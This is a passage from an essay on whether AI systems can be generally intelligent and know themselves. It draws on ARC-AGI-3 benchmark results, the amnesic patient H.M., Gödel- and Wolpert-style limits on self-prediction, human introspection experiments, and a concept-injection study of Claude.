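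GPT-6 Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort fit this explanation. With its reasoning preserved, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. On the standard setup, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort, 17.5% at low effort, and 35.2% with reasoning turned off. It may have scored higher with reasoning off than at low effort because it then had no private reasoning to lose.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the benchmark's standard setup. With its reasoning preserved and its older context compressed, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the standard setup.

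ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which setup is the better test. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare companies' models under identical conditions, and thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's reply that a benchmark always measures a model together with the technical setup around it. For comparisons with people, preserving the model's reasoning between moves seems fairer, because the human players could remember theirs. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

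Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even an AI that solved a game might need many more actions than a person. About half a year later, in the setup that preserved its reasoning, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

The result is less impressive if efficiency includes money. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses. Smaller systems are catching up, though. Frieder's agents, which use an open-source model without internet access, scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with nine hours on a single graphics card.

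These scores are strong evidence against the claim that a model with fixed parameters can't learn anything new. Frieder's agents, for instance, did no training on the test games and learned them only through their context and their own files. But developers could have prepared models by training them on similar games. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. When Gemini 3 solved one, its reasoning used the puzzles' standard colour code, although the code wasn't in the prompt. The foundation keeps most of the new games private and tries to make them unlike the public ones, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

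The test also covers only short-term learning. Each game is separate and has fixed rules and a definite goal, so a high score doesn't show that a system could learn a job over several months. For longer tasks, researchers are giving models better access to records of their earlier work. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the competition's paper prize for a method that keeps a complete history of a model's observations and actions and lets the model search it with code. A model with such a history could meet the requirement to keep acquiring knowledge, even if its parameters never changed.

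### A man who could form almost no new memories

A well-known medical case separates intelligence from lasting memory. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008. Molaison was 27 and had severe epilepsy. Scoville removed the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. The seizures became less frequent, but Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him.

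Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described the case in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957). When Milner tested Molaison in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27. His IQ was 112, up from 104 before the operation, possibly because he was having fewer seizures. He scored 67 on a standard memory test, where 100 is about average. Once he moved on to a new task, he couldn't recall the previous one or recognise it if Milner gave it to him again.

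Molaison could still hold information in mind while he concentrated on it. He once remembered the number 584 for fifteen minutes by working out sums that connected its digits. Soon after his attention shifted, he forgot the number, the sums and that anyone had asked him to remember anything. A language model similarly loses access to information that drops out of its context window.

If Molaison was still generally intelligent in 1955, then general intelligence does not require a constant supply of new conscious memories. It seems natural to describe him as an intelligent man with a terrible memory, and it would be odd to say that he stopped being generally intelligent on the day of the operation. The definition of Hendrycks and colleagues implies that he lost part of his general intelligence, since he would have scored close to zero on long-term memory storage, but that seems a less natural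 way to describe him.

His IQ is weaker evidence than it looks, because most IQ tests consist of short problems that need no lasting new memories, so they would hardly measure the ability he had lost. The loss was severe in daily life, and he needed other people to look after him until he died.

Molaison had also been learning for 27 years before the operation, and already had a language, general knowledge, and years of practice with objects and people. His case therefore shows at most that someone can remain intelligent after most lasting learning has stopped, not that anyone could become intelligent without learning. One could make a similar claim about a language model with fixed parameters, which also learned a great deal before its learning stopped.

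Molaison did not stop learning completely, either. In 1962 Milner reported that she had asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. This is hard at first because the mirror makes movements towards and away from the body look reversed. He made far fewer mistakes after three days of practice, although each day he had no memory of having tried it before. He also eventually learned the floor plan of a house he moved into after the operation. So he is a counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires new conscious memories, but not to the weaker claim that it requires some kind of continued learning.

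He could improve a skill through practice but couldn't keep a record of what had happened, while a language model with notes can keep an excellent record but can't improve its underlying skills.

### Does intelligence need a life in the world?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that what matters is how a system acquires its knowledge. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, growing up and taking part in a culture. Ragnar Fjelland, a philosopher of science, revived the argument in *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized* (2020). It has roughly three steps:

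1. Much of what people know is tacit, meaning that they can use it but can't fully put it into words. Most people know how close to stand to a stranger, for example, but couldn't state a rule that covers lifts, funerals and crowded bars.
2. People acquire this knowledge by living in the world with a body and among other people.
3. Computers are not in the world in this sense, so they can't acquire it.

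The first step was a serious objection to the AI of Dreyfus's time, when programmers tried to write knowledge down as explicit rules. It is weaker against neural networks, which learn from examples rather than stated rules. Fjelland accepts that such networks can have something like tacit knowledge, but thinks this works only in idealised worlds such as board games.

In an idealised world, a system can become an expert through self-play alone. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. It had no body, childhood or culture, and had studied no human games. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, so it is a counterexample only if expert judgement in one narrow field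 is enough for general intelligence.

Physical skill can come partly from simulation, as long as the people who build the simulation know enough about the real world. In 2019 OpenAI trained a neural network in simulation to control a robot hand, for the equivalent of thousands of years of practice. The programmers varied the size of the objects, the friction and the gravity so that the network had to adapt to different conditions. The real hand could then turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, although it succeeded in only about 20% of attempts from the hardest scrambles.

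Language models are the most serious challenge, because they have learned about so many subjects from text. They now also contribute to original research. Faisal reports, for example, that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was posed in 1859, though I know of no accepted proof. Mathematics is arguably another idealised world, but human mathematicians find it extremely difficult, and Claude can work in it without the experience people gain in childhood.

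A defender of Dreyfus can answer that people with bodies wrote the text, so the models depend on what millions of people learned from living in the world. That is probably right, but it changes the claim. Dreyfus and Fjelland hold that a system has to live in the world itself, while this reply requires only that its information come from someone who did.

People borrow in this way too. The sociologist Harry Collins raised the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy, and at sixty had never used her hands. She had learned about the world mainly from people who talked and read to her, yet Sacks found her highly intelligent and well read. Dreyfus replied that she still had a body, with a front and a back, and that other people cared for her and moved her around. This is true, but it reduces what intelligence requires to much less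 than a normal physical life.

The importance of the body also depends on what counts as general. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave physical abilities out of their definition because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory abilities, including smell, touch and the control of movement, that appear in the psychological sources Hendrycks and colleagues used but not in their list. Someone who thinks a general intelligence must be able to comfort a baby or repair a roof will find the list too short and have more sympathy for Dreyfus.

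The evidence so far counts against the claim that a system needs a body and its own lived experience to learn a wide range of intellectual skills. It doesn't show that a system can do without information from the world. A model that stops receiving such information will still be able to prove theorems ten years later, but it won't know who is president or whether a river crossing has flooded.

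## Can any system know itself completely?

Suppose an artist paints a perfectly detailed map of a town on the ground of the town square. The map is now part of the town, so it has to include a small picture of itself, which has to include a smaller one, and so on forever. If every self-description worked like this, nothing finite could contain a complete description of itself, and complete self-awareness would be impossible.

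### Can a system contain its own description?

Some self-descriptions avoid the problem. Here is an instruction in English:

Write this out twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this out twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys it writes the quoted words once without quotation marks and once with them. The result is the whole instruction, correct to the last character. In the programming language Python, this line prints itself by the same trick:

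`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The English instruction has two halves, an order and a quoted copy of the order. The quoted half contains no copy of itself and doesn't need one, because the reader uses it twice, once as the words of the order and once as the text to put in quotation marks. The regress therefore stops after one step. The map can't stop the regress this way because everything in the town, including the map, needs its own mark on the map.

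The logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, the recursion theorem. Take any mechanical way of turning one program into another, and write f(n) for the program that it makes out of program n. However f works, there is some program n that behaves exactly as f(n) does. A self-printing program follows in three steps:

1. For any text y, it is easy to write a program r(y) that ignores its input and prints y. A computer can do this rewriting mechanically.
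2. By the recursion theorem, some program n behaves exactly as r(n) does.
3. r(n) prints n, so program n prints n, which is its own text.

A program can do more with its own text than print it. The theorem lets a programmer write any program as if it began with the line "get a copy of my own code". The program can then count its own characters, search itself for a spelling mistake, or send a copy of itself to another computer.

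Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, concludes that a deterministic physical system can contain a complete theory of itself if it can run any program. But Svozil adds that the system may not be able to discover this theory by observing itself, because no general method can work out a system's rules from its behaviour. For example, an engineer could store a robot's full code in its memory, but without that copy the robot could watch itself for years and never reconstruct the code.

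Complete self-description in this sense covers a system's program, but not its full state at each moment as it runs. Suppose a computer has 1,000 bits of memory and reserves 400 of them for a record of its current state. The memory can be in 2^1000 states, but the record has only 2^400 possible values, so many states must share the same record, and the computer can't always identify its exact state from the record.

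### Can a system predict itself?

A program that has its own text could try to predict itself by running a simulation. But the simulated copy would then start to simulate a copy of its own, and so on, and the original would never get an answer. A cleverer forecasting method might avoid this by taking shortcuts. To show that no method always works, one can build a system that looks up the forecast and does the opposite, much like the sequence that defeats any given predictor:

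1. Suppose there is a program F that reads the text of any other program and always correctly forecasts whether it will flash a red light or a green one.
2. Write a program C that starts by getting a copy of its own text, as Kleene's theorem allows.
3. Have C run F on that text.
4. If F forecasts green, C flashes red. If F forecasts red, C flashes green.

F is either wrong about C or never gives an answer, so no program can do what F is supposed to do. C contains the forecasting method and has access to all of its own code, but it still can't reliably predict its own behavior, because it uses the forecast to decide what to do.

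Some systems can still predict themselves. A program that always flashes green can include the correct forecast "green", and someone who predicts that she will have tea at four, and then has it, has predicted herself correctly. The argument rules out a forecasting method that is right about every system, including those that respond to its forecasts.

Physicists and philosophers have asked what this means for a deterministic universe, where the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every particle, and could see the future as plainly as the past. In a paper from around 1950, Karl Popper argued that prediction has limits even in classical physics, which has no quantum randomness. Takács credits this paper with introducing the argument that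 a physical predictor cannot predict itself. The predictor's forecasting is one of the events in the world, so it has to forecast that too.

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, explains where such a predictor fails. A box can be built to flash red when someone feeds it the prediction "green", and green when someone feeds it "red". The box is simple and deterministic, and a bystander who sees which prediction goes in can say which light will come on. But a predictor that has to reveal its forecast to the box can't get it right. It would need to know what it was going to predict, and as soon as it knew, it would have to change its prediction.

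Keeping the forecast secret helps against this box but not against every device. In 1965 Michael Scriven described one that has the same information as the predictor and computes the forecast itself. The outcome may then depend on which calculates faster.

Takács concludes that scientific determinism contradicts itself. That follows if determinism means that something inside the universe could predict everything, but not if it means only that earlier states fix later ones. Ismael points out that the laws yield a definite future only from the total state of the world. However many facts a predictor has collected, a distant object it doesn't know about could change the forces and therefore the outcome, and no predictor inside the world can check that it has included everything. In relativity, some events that will affect the predictor tomorrow are too far away for any signal from them to have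 reached it today.

Predictions that influence events can also help make themselves true, which Ismael calls the upside of such effects. A machine asked whether the answer it is about to display is "no" can't answer correctly, but if asked whether the answer is "yes", it can't be wrong. Similarly, a diner who announces that she will have the soup is deciding, not calculating what her brain will do, and her announcement helps to make itself true.

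### Wolpert's proof that no device can infer itself

The argument about program C concerns computers. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, removes that restriction by defining prediction without mentioning how the predictor works. The same definition covers observation and memory. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a simpler presentation. It uses four symbols:

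- u is a possible history of the whole universe.
- X(u) is the device's setup in that history, including the question it has to answer.
- Y(u) is the device's answer, where 1 means yes and −1 means no. The device must give each answer in at least one history.
- Γ(u) (gamma) is the fact in question, such as whether the sky is clear at noon.

An inference device is simply the pair X and Y. It infers Γ if, for each value that Γ can have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question whether Γ has that value. The guarantee has to hold in every history with that setup. Here is a tiny universe with three possible histories, adapted from one of Wolpert's examples:

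| History | Question | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is it clear? | Yes | Clear |
| B | Is it cloudy? | No | Clear |
| C | Is it clear? | No | Cloudy |

The device infers the weather because it correctly answers whichever question it gets. But if the question is about the device's own answer, such as "Is your answer no?", a setup that guarantees a correct reply would have to make Y(u) equal 1 exactly when Y(u) equals −1, which is impossible. So no device can infer itself.

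Two independent devices, Alice and Bob, also cannot both infer each other. Independent here means that any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. If Bob can infer Alice, some setup of his makes his answer always match hers. If Alice can infer Bob, some setup of hers makes her answer always the opposite of his. Because the devices are independent, both setups could occur together, and their answers would then have to be both the same and different.

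These proofs assume very little. They hold in a universe with only a few possible histories, for devices more powerful than any computer, and whatever the laws of physics are. They hold even if the device answers after the event, or if someone puts the correct answer into its program beforehand. Wolpert's definition is also generous, since it counts correct answers that a device reaches by accident. The proofs also apply to a team of devices with a supervisor, because the team counts as one device.

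The main assumptions are that the device is part of the universe it is asked about, that it must answer yes or no, and that its answers must be guaranteed correct. A device that is right 99% of the time, or that can decline to answer, may do very well. Wolpert accepts that the limits often don't matter in practice, because people usually want to know about particular things, and for any given fact some possible device can infer it. But complete self-prediction requires answering every question about oneself correctly, so a single unanswerable question rules it out.

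### Can a system prove that its own reasoning is consistent?

A system that can't predict everything it will do is also limited in establishing that its reasoning is sound. This limit comes from Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which concerns formal systems. Such systems have fixed axioms and rules, so a computer can check whether any given proof is correct. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial.

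The theorem states that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel showed how to translate statements about proofs into statements about numbers, and so found a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when the system has no proof of G. The rest of the argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the system proves G. It can check that proof, so it also proves that G has a proof, which amounts to the denial of G. The system is then inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true.
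2. The reasoning in step 1 is simple enough for the system to carry out itself. It therefore proves "if this system is consistent, then G".
3. If the system also proved "this system is consistent", it could combine the two and prove G.
4. By step 1, it would then be inconsistent.

An inconsistent system, by contrast, can prove that it is consistent, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. So a system's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to trust the system.

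A different system can sometimes provide the consistency proof. Gerhard Gentzen proved that ordinary arithmetic is consistent by using a principle that goes beyond it, so his proof depends on that principle also being consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem doesn't stop a system from proving many other things about itself, such as how long its axioms are or that a particular calculation will finish.

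### Can an agent certify its own generality?

Majumdar claims that these limits extend to general intelligence, and that an agent with finite resources cannot certify that it is an AGI. If so, a self-improving machine could never be sure that it, or a successor it designed, was generally intelligent.

The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns behavioural properties: those that depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. The theorem states that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Generality, as Majumdar defines it, is a behavioural property.

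No certifier can always recognise AGI correctly. Suppose one could, and that someone also has an AGI program. Take any other program P, and write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, behaves like the AGI. The new program is an AGI only if P finishes, so the certifier would reveal whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this for every P.

This shows that no agent has a procedure that gives the right answer about all agents, and Majumdar's formal corollary is limited to that. The conclusion in the summary leaves out the words "all agents" and is that an agent can't certify itself, which doesn't follow. Turing's result still allows a proof that a particular program finishes, such as one that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 and stops. Likewise, an agent that can't judge every possible program may still be able to find a correct proof about its own.

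Majumdar's certifier also has to answer yes or no in every case. A more cautious certifier could answer "yes" when it finds a proof that an agent is general and "don't know" otherwise. It would miss some general agents but never approve one that isn't general. A self-improving machine could use it by adopting only the successors that pass.

Another problem is that the resource budget for Majumdar's agents can include a time limit. The proof of Rice's theorem uses a program that would break this limit, because it may run P for any length of time before doing anything else. If there is a finite list of tasks that a computer can simulate, each with a time limit, a certifier could in principle settle the matter by running the agent on every task. This might take far more time than the agent has, but the question would still be decidable.

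Majumdar also argues that no sound formal theory could prove exactly the true statements of the form "this agent is an AGI". The proof has a gap. It assumes that whenever an agent isn't an AGI, the theory can prove that too, but the stated conditions don't guarantee this.

Majumdar accepts that an agent can measure its performance on tasks it has seen, but says it can't certify anything about unseen ones. But random sampling provides good evidence about unseen tasks. Suppose an AGI is allowed to fail at most 5% of tasks, and an agent succeeds at all 100 tasks drawn at random. If its true failure rate were above 5%, the chance of it succeeding at all 100 would be less than 0.6%. This evidence isn't proof, and it applies only to the distribution the tasks came from, but people rarely have better evidence of their own abilities.

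Gödel's theorem does rule out one way for a machine to verify itself. Suppose a machine adopts a successor only after proving that everything the successor can prove is true. If the successor uses the same axioms and rules, the machine would have to prove its own system consistent, which it can't do unless the system is inconsistent.

### Lucas's argument that minds are not machines

If Gödel's theorem limits what machines can establish about themselves, one might ask whether it limits people too. Lucas thinks it doesn't, and that this proves that minds aren't machines. His argument has five steps:

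1. A machine follows fixed rules, so everything it can assert as true is a theorem of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which is true but which the machine can't assert.
3. A human mind can see that the sentence is true.
4. The mind can therefore do something that this machine can't, so it isn't this machine.
5. The same reasoning works for any machine that anyone proposes, so the mind isn't a machine at all.

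Adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't repair the machine, because the result is a new machine with a Gödel sentence of its own. Adding a rule that generates an endless series of such sentences fails for the same reason.

Lucas connects this to self-awareness. He treats the Gödel sentence as a question to the machine about its own workings. The machine can in a sense consider its own performance, but it can't take the result into account without gaining a "new part" and so becoming a different machine. A conscious being, he argues, needs no such part, so he calls it "already complete" and says it has "no Achilles' heel". He admits that his thesis here is becoming "more a matter of conceptual analysis than mathematical discovery".

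The claim about the new part confuses a machine's ability to consider itself with its ability to prove one particular sentence about itself. By Kleene's theorem, a machine can obtain its full program and use it in any calculation without anyone adding anything. It does need a new axiom to prove that sentence, which is a real limit on what it can prove.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), also concluding that human understanding can't be computation. He then proposed that consciousness arises from quantum processes that physics can't yet explain and a computer couldn't imitate. That proposal needs separate evidence, since Gödel's theorem isn't about the brain. The Gödelian part of Penrose's case faces much the same difficulty as Lucas's, which is explaining how people could know that their own reasoning is sound.

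### Do people know that they are consistent?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked the third step. Gödel proved only that a system's Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent. Good (2003) makes the same condition explicit in *Human and Machine Logic*, where a person who understands Gödel's construction will believe the sentence "if he believes the system is consistent". The machine can also prove that its Gödel sentence is true if it is consistent. To do better, the person has to know that the machine is consistent, and a machine complicated enough to match a human mind may be far too complicated for anyone to check.

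Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system can prove everything, including its own Gödel sentence, so Lucas's argument wouldn't apply to it.

Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, an essay first published in 1967, rebuilds the argument to find out what it does establish. Imagine a mathematician, Ruth, who proves only true statements and knows this about herself. Benacerraf's reconstruction implies that the following three claims about Ruth and a machine can't all be true:

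1. Ruth can prove that the machine's system includes basic arithmetic.
2. Ruth can prove that she can prove everything the machine can.
3. The machine can prove everything that Ruth can.

If the second claim is true, Ruth can prove that the machine is consistent, because it proves only things that she can prove, and those are all true. By the third claim, the machine can also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, the machine is then inconsistent, and so is Ruth, who can prove everything it does. This contradicts the assumption that she proves only truths.

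Lucas would reject the third claim and conclude that Ruth can do more than any machine. Benacerraf replies that one could just as well reject one of the others. Ruth may be a machine whose program is too complicated for her to work out. Benacerraf concludes that if people are machines, they are by nature unable to follow the ancient instruction to know themselves.

This is compatible with Kleene's theorem, which allows a machine to have its own program, because Ruth could have a correct printout of her program without knowing that it was hers. Even if a brain scan convinced her that it was, she could avoid contradiction by giving up her certainty that she proves only truths. If she is a machine, she can't prove both that the program is hers and that she proves only truths.

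### Lucas's replies

In *Satan stultified*, a rejoinder first published in 1968, Lucas (2003) compares the argument to a debate. His opponent names a machine and claims that Lucas is that machine. Lucas is consistent, so the opponent has to grant that the machine is too. Lucas can then assert its Gödel sentence, which the machine can't do, so the claim is false. Lucas thinks that if the opponent refuses to name a machine, the claim that he is one has no content.

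The last point is too hasty, because people often know that something exists without being able to identify it. For example, everyone has an exact number of hairs on their head, although nobody knows what it is. Similarly, there could be a program that describes how Lucas reasons, and neuroscience could provide evidence that it exists without ever producing it in full.

Lucas also accuses Benacerraf of claiming to be some machine while having to admit, of each particular machine, that he isn't that one. But Lucas can rule out a particular machine only if he knows that it is consistent. To find out, he asks his opponent whether the machine can prove its Gödel sentence, since it is consistent if and only if it can't. He insists that anyone who claims to know the machine well should be able to answer. An honest opponent may not know, however, even if the machine matches Lucas perfectly. The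 debate format therefore doesn't remove the need to know one's own consistency.

Lucas answers that people can know they are consistent without a formal proof. Gödel showed that a system can't prove its own consistency from within, but his theorem doesn't rule out informal arguments, and Lucas offers several. He argues that people contradict themselves by mistake rather than as a policy, and correct contradictions when they notice them. An inconsistent machine would assert anything, whereas people are selective about what they say. He adds that people can decide to be consistent, and must assume that they are in order to think at all. In the rejoinder he calls belief in one's own consistency "an act of faith".

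These are good reasons for people to keep trusting their reasoning, but they don't prove that it contains no contradiction. Early set theory seemed obviously right until mathematicians found that it was inconsistent, and even before they found out, they weren't willing to assert just anything. A contradiction may be so well hidden that nobody ever uses it. And as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out, people may have to assume that they are consistent and still be wrong.

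It is also unclear why a machine couldn't use informal arguments. Benacerraf imagines a machine called Maud that goes through Gödel's reasoning about herself and becomes convinced that her Gödel sentence is true, without counting this as a proof. Lucas replies that a machine does everything by rule, so its informal convictions are also theorems of some formal system, perhaps a larger one. This is a strong reply, because the larger system has a Gödel sentence too. But if people are machines, their informal convictions are also theorems of a formal system with its own Gödel sentence. Lucas says a mind can safely assert its own consistency because it isn't a machine, which is what he set out to prove. Someone who doesn't already believe this has little reason to think human confidence is more reliable than Maud's.

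### Where the argument stands

Lucas's argument remains controversial and hasn't shown that minds aren't machines. Its most defensible conclusion is that either no formal system captures everything people can prove in arithmetic, or one does but people can't understand it well enough to establish that it is consistent. Gödel's theorems don't determine which is true.

Some critics try to avoid the choice by pointing out that people die, so each person produces only a finite number of statements, all of which a machine could store. Lucas replies that what matters is what a person could do, not what they do before they die. That is reasonable, but it makes his argument about an idealised mind with endless time and no lapses of attention, rather than about anyone's actual self-knowledge.

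The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave a more direct reply to the claim that minds have no Achilles' heel. Consider the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently say so. Lucas could object that this is a trick with words, whereas a Gödel sentence is about numbers. But his argument that conscious beings are complete relies on treating the Gödel sentence as a question put to a system about itself, and Whiteley's sentence puts Lucas in a similar position.

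Even if Lucas were right that minds aren't machines, seeing the truth of Gödel sentences wouldn't amount to complete self-knowledge. A mathematician could recognise every one of them and still not know why she lost her temper that morning. Wolpert's result would apply to her too, because it doesn't assume that the predictor is a computer. For example, she can't correctly answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer be no?"

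## How well do people and AI systems know themselves?

No system can answer every question about itself correctly, but logic doesn't rule out knowing a great deal. Experiments can show how much people and AI systems know about themselves. The main difficulty is that a correct statement about oneself may only be a good guess. Someone who says she bought an umbrella because it was raining may remember deciding to, or may just know why people buy umbrellas. To tell self-knowledge from guessing, researchers look for cases where they know the true cause of a behavior and it isn't the obvious one.

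### Do people know why they choose?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

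In another of their studies, 152 students read a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had made the scene more moving. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect, so having read the description gave the others no advantage in judging its influence.

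Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their judgments using general theories about what usually influences people, rather than by observing the actual causes. These explanations are right when the theory happens to fit.

An older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier shows that people can solve a problem without knowing how they did it. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had first seen a useless hint, and all of them said that it had helped and the real one hadn't.

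These results don't show how often people are wrong in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations where they expected mistakes. The position effect also appears only in the totals across all shoppers. Some shoppers who picked the pair on the right would have picked the same pair in any position, and they were correct to deny that position had influenced them.

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch people giving reasons that couldn't be true. An experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

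People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once. Even counting every later sign of detection, they noticed no more than 26%. In most of the other cases, they explained a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Independent raters found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

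However, people may notice a swap without saying so. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes a computer version in which 41 people each saw eight swaps of colour photographs. They reported 56% of the swaps immediately. Once told about the trick, they picked out 84%, and rarely chose a trial that had no swap. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened at swaps they hadn't reported. Ten people said nothing about the swaps while explaining their choices, and nine of them thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

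The results were weaker with black-and-white faces, which were closer to those in the original test. Another 23 people reported 60% of these swaps immediately and picked out 43% afterwards. They neither reported nor later picked out about a quarter of the swaps.

The original 13% therefore probably understates how often people notice. But eight of the ten participants who stayed silent admitted giving reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. They may have been trying to cooperate more than deceiving themselves. Either way, a fluent explanation is poor evidence of how someone decided.

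### Can people do better with help?

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with 30 people and added a guided interview after some of the choices. With the photograph face down, an interviewer spent 17 to 45 minutes asking the person to recall what they had looked at first, what happened next, and how they knew they had decided. The interviewer never asked why, because that question prompts people to theorize. People detected 80% of the swaps (20 of 25) after the interview, compared with 33% (16 of 48) without it.

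This is a large difference, although the study was small and the interviewer knew which photographs were wrong. The interviews clearly helped people remember what they had seen, and perhaps how they chose. Anyone who spends half an hour recalling a face should find it easier to spot a different one, even with no idea why they preferred the first. So the results don't show that people had found the causes of their preferences, which the researchers couldn't check independently.

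In 1980, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon answered critics of introspection by arguing that people's reports are reliable when they put into words what they are attending to at that moment. Someone multiplying 24 by 7 aloud might say "four sevens are twenty-eight, carry the two". Reports are less reliable when people have to reconstruct their thoughts later, and least reliable when people are asked about something they never attended to, because they can only infer an answer.

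*Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (Hurlburt, 1990) treats this debate as typical of the polarised positions on introspection. But both sides can accept the stockings result. The shoppers were presumably thinking about quality, not position, so they had no memory of a position effect to report.

### Split brains and unnoticed paralysis

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. The left half usually controls speech. After the operation, it receives almost no information about things that appear briefly on the left side of the patient's view, because signals from that side go only to the right half.

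In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S. They showed him a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken. His left hand, which the right half of the brain controls, pointed to a shovel, presumably because of the snow. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that spoke hadn't seen the snowy scene, but he gave a reason instead of saying he didn't know.

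The case shows that someone can readily explain an action even when the part of the brain that produces the explanation has no information about the cause. Few people have had this operation, so the case doesn't establish how often others invent reasons.

People can also be unaware of a serious disability, a condition called anosognosia. The neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the term in 1914 for patients who didn't seem to know that one side of their body was paralysed. One was a woman who had kept most of her mental abilities. When asked to move her right arm, she did so at once. When asked to move her left arm, she stayed still and silent, as if the request were meant for somebody else. Other patients say that the paralysed arm is tired, or insist that it has just moved.

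A patient with anosognosia can admit to one disability and deny another, possibly because a stroke can damage both the brain's ability to make a movement and its ability to notice when that movement fails.

### Planting a thought in a language model

Language models learn from vast numbers of human descriptions of thoughts and feelings, so they can describe an inner life fluently whether or not they have any access to their own workings. In 2025, for instance, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. The model described the method taught in schools, of carrying the 1. The researchers' analysis of the network showed that it had instead combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit.

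A better test is to change a model's internal state and see whether its reports change accordingly. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes an experiment of this kind, which Anthropic first published in 2025:

1. Record the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text, for the request "Tell me about bread". Subtract the average activations for the same request with other words. The result is a pattern that represents bread.
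2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its network. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. In some trials, add a multiple of the bread pattern to the activations at one layer of the network. In the others, add nothing.
4. Count a trial as a success only if the model answers coherently, says that it detects a thought, names the right concept, and reports the detection before it has written the word.

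At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so its underlying false-alarm rate was probably below 3%.

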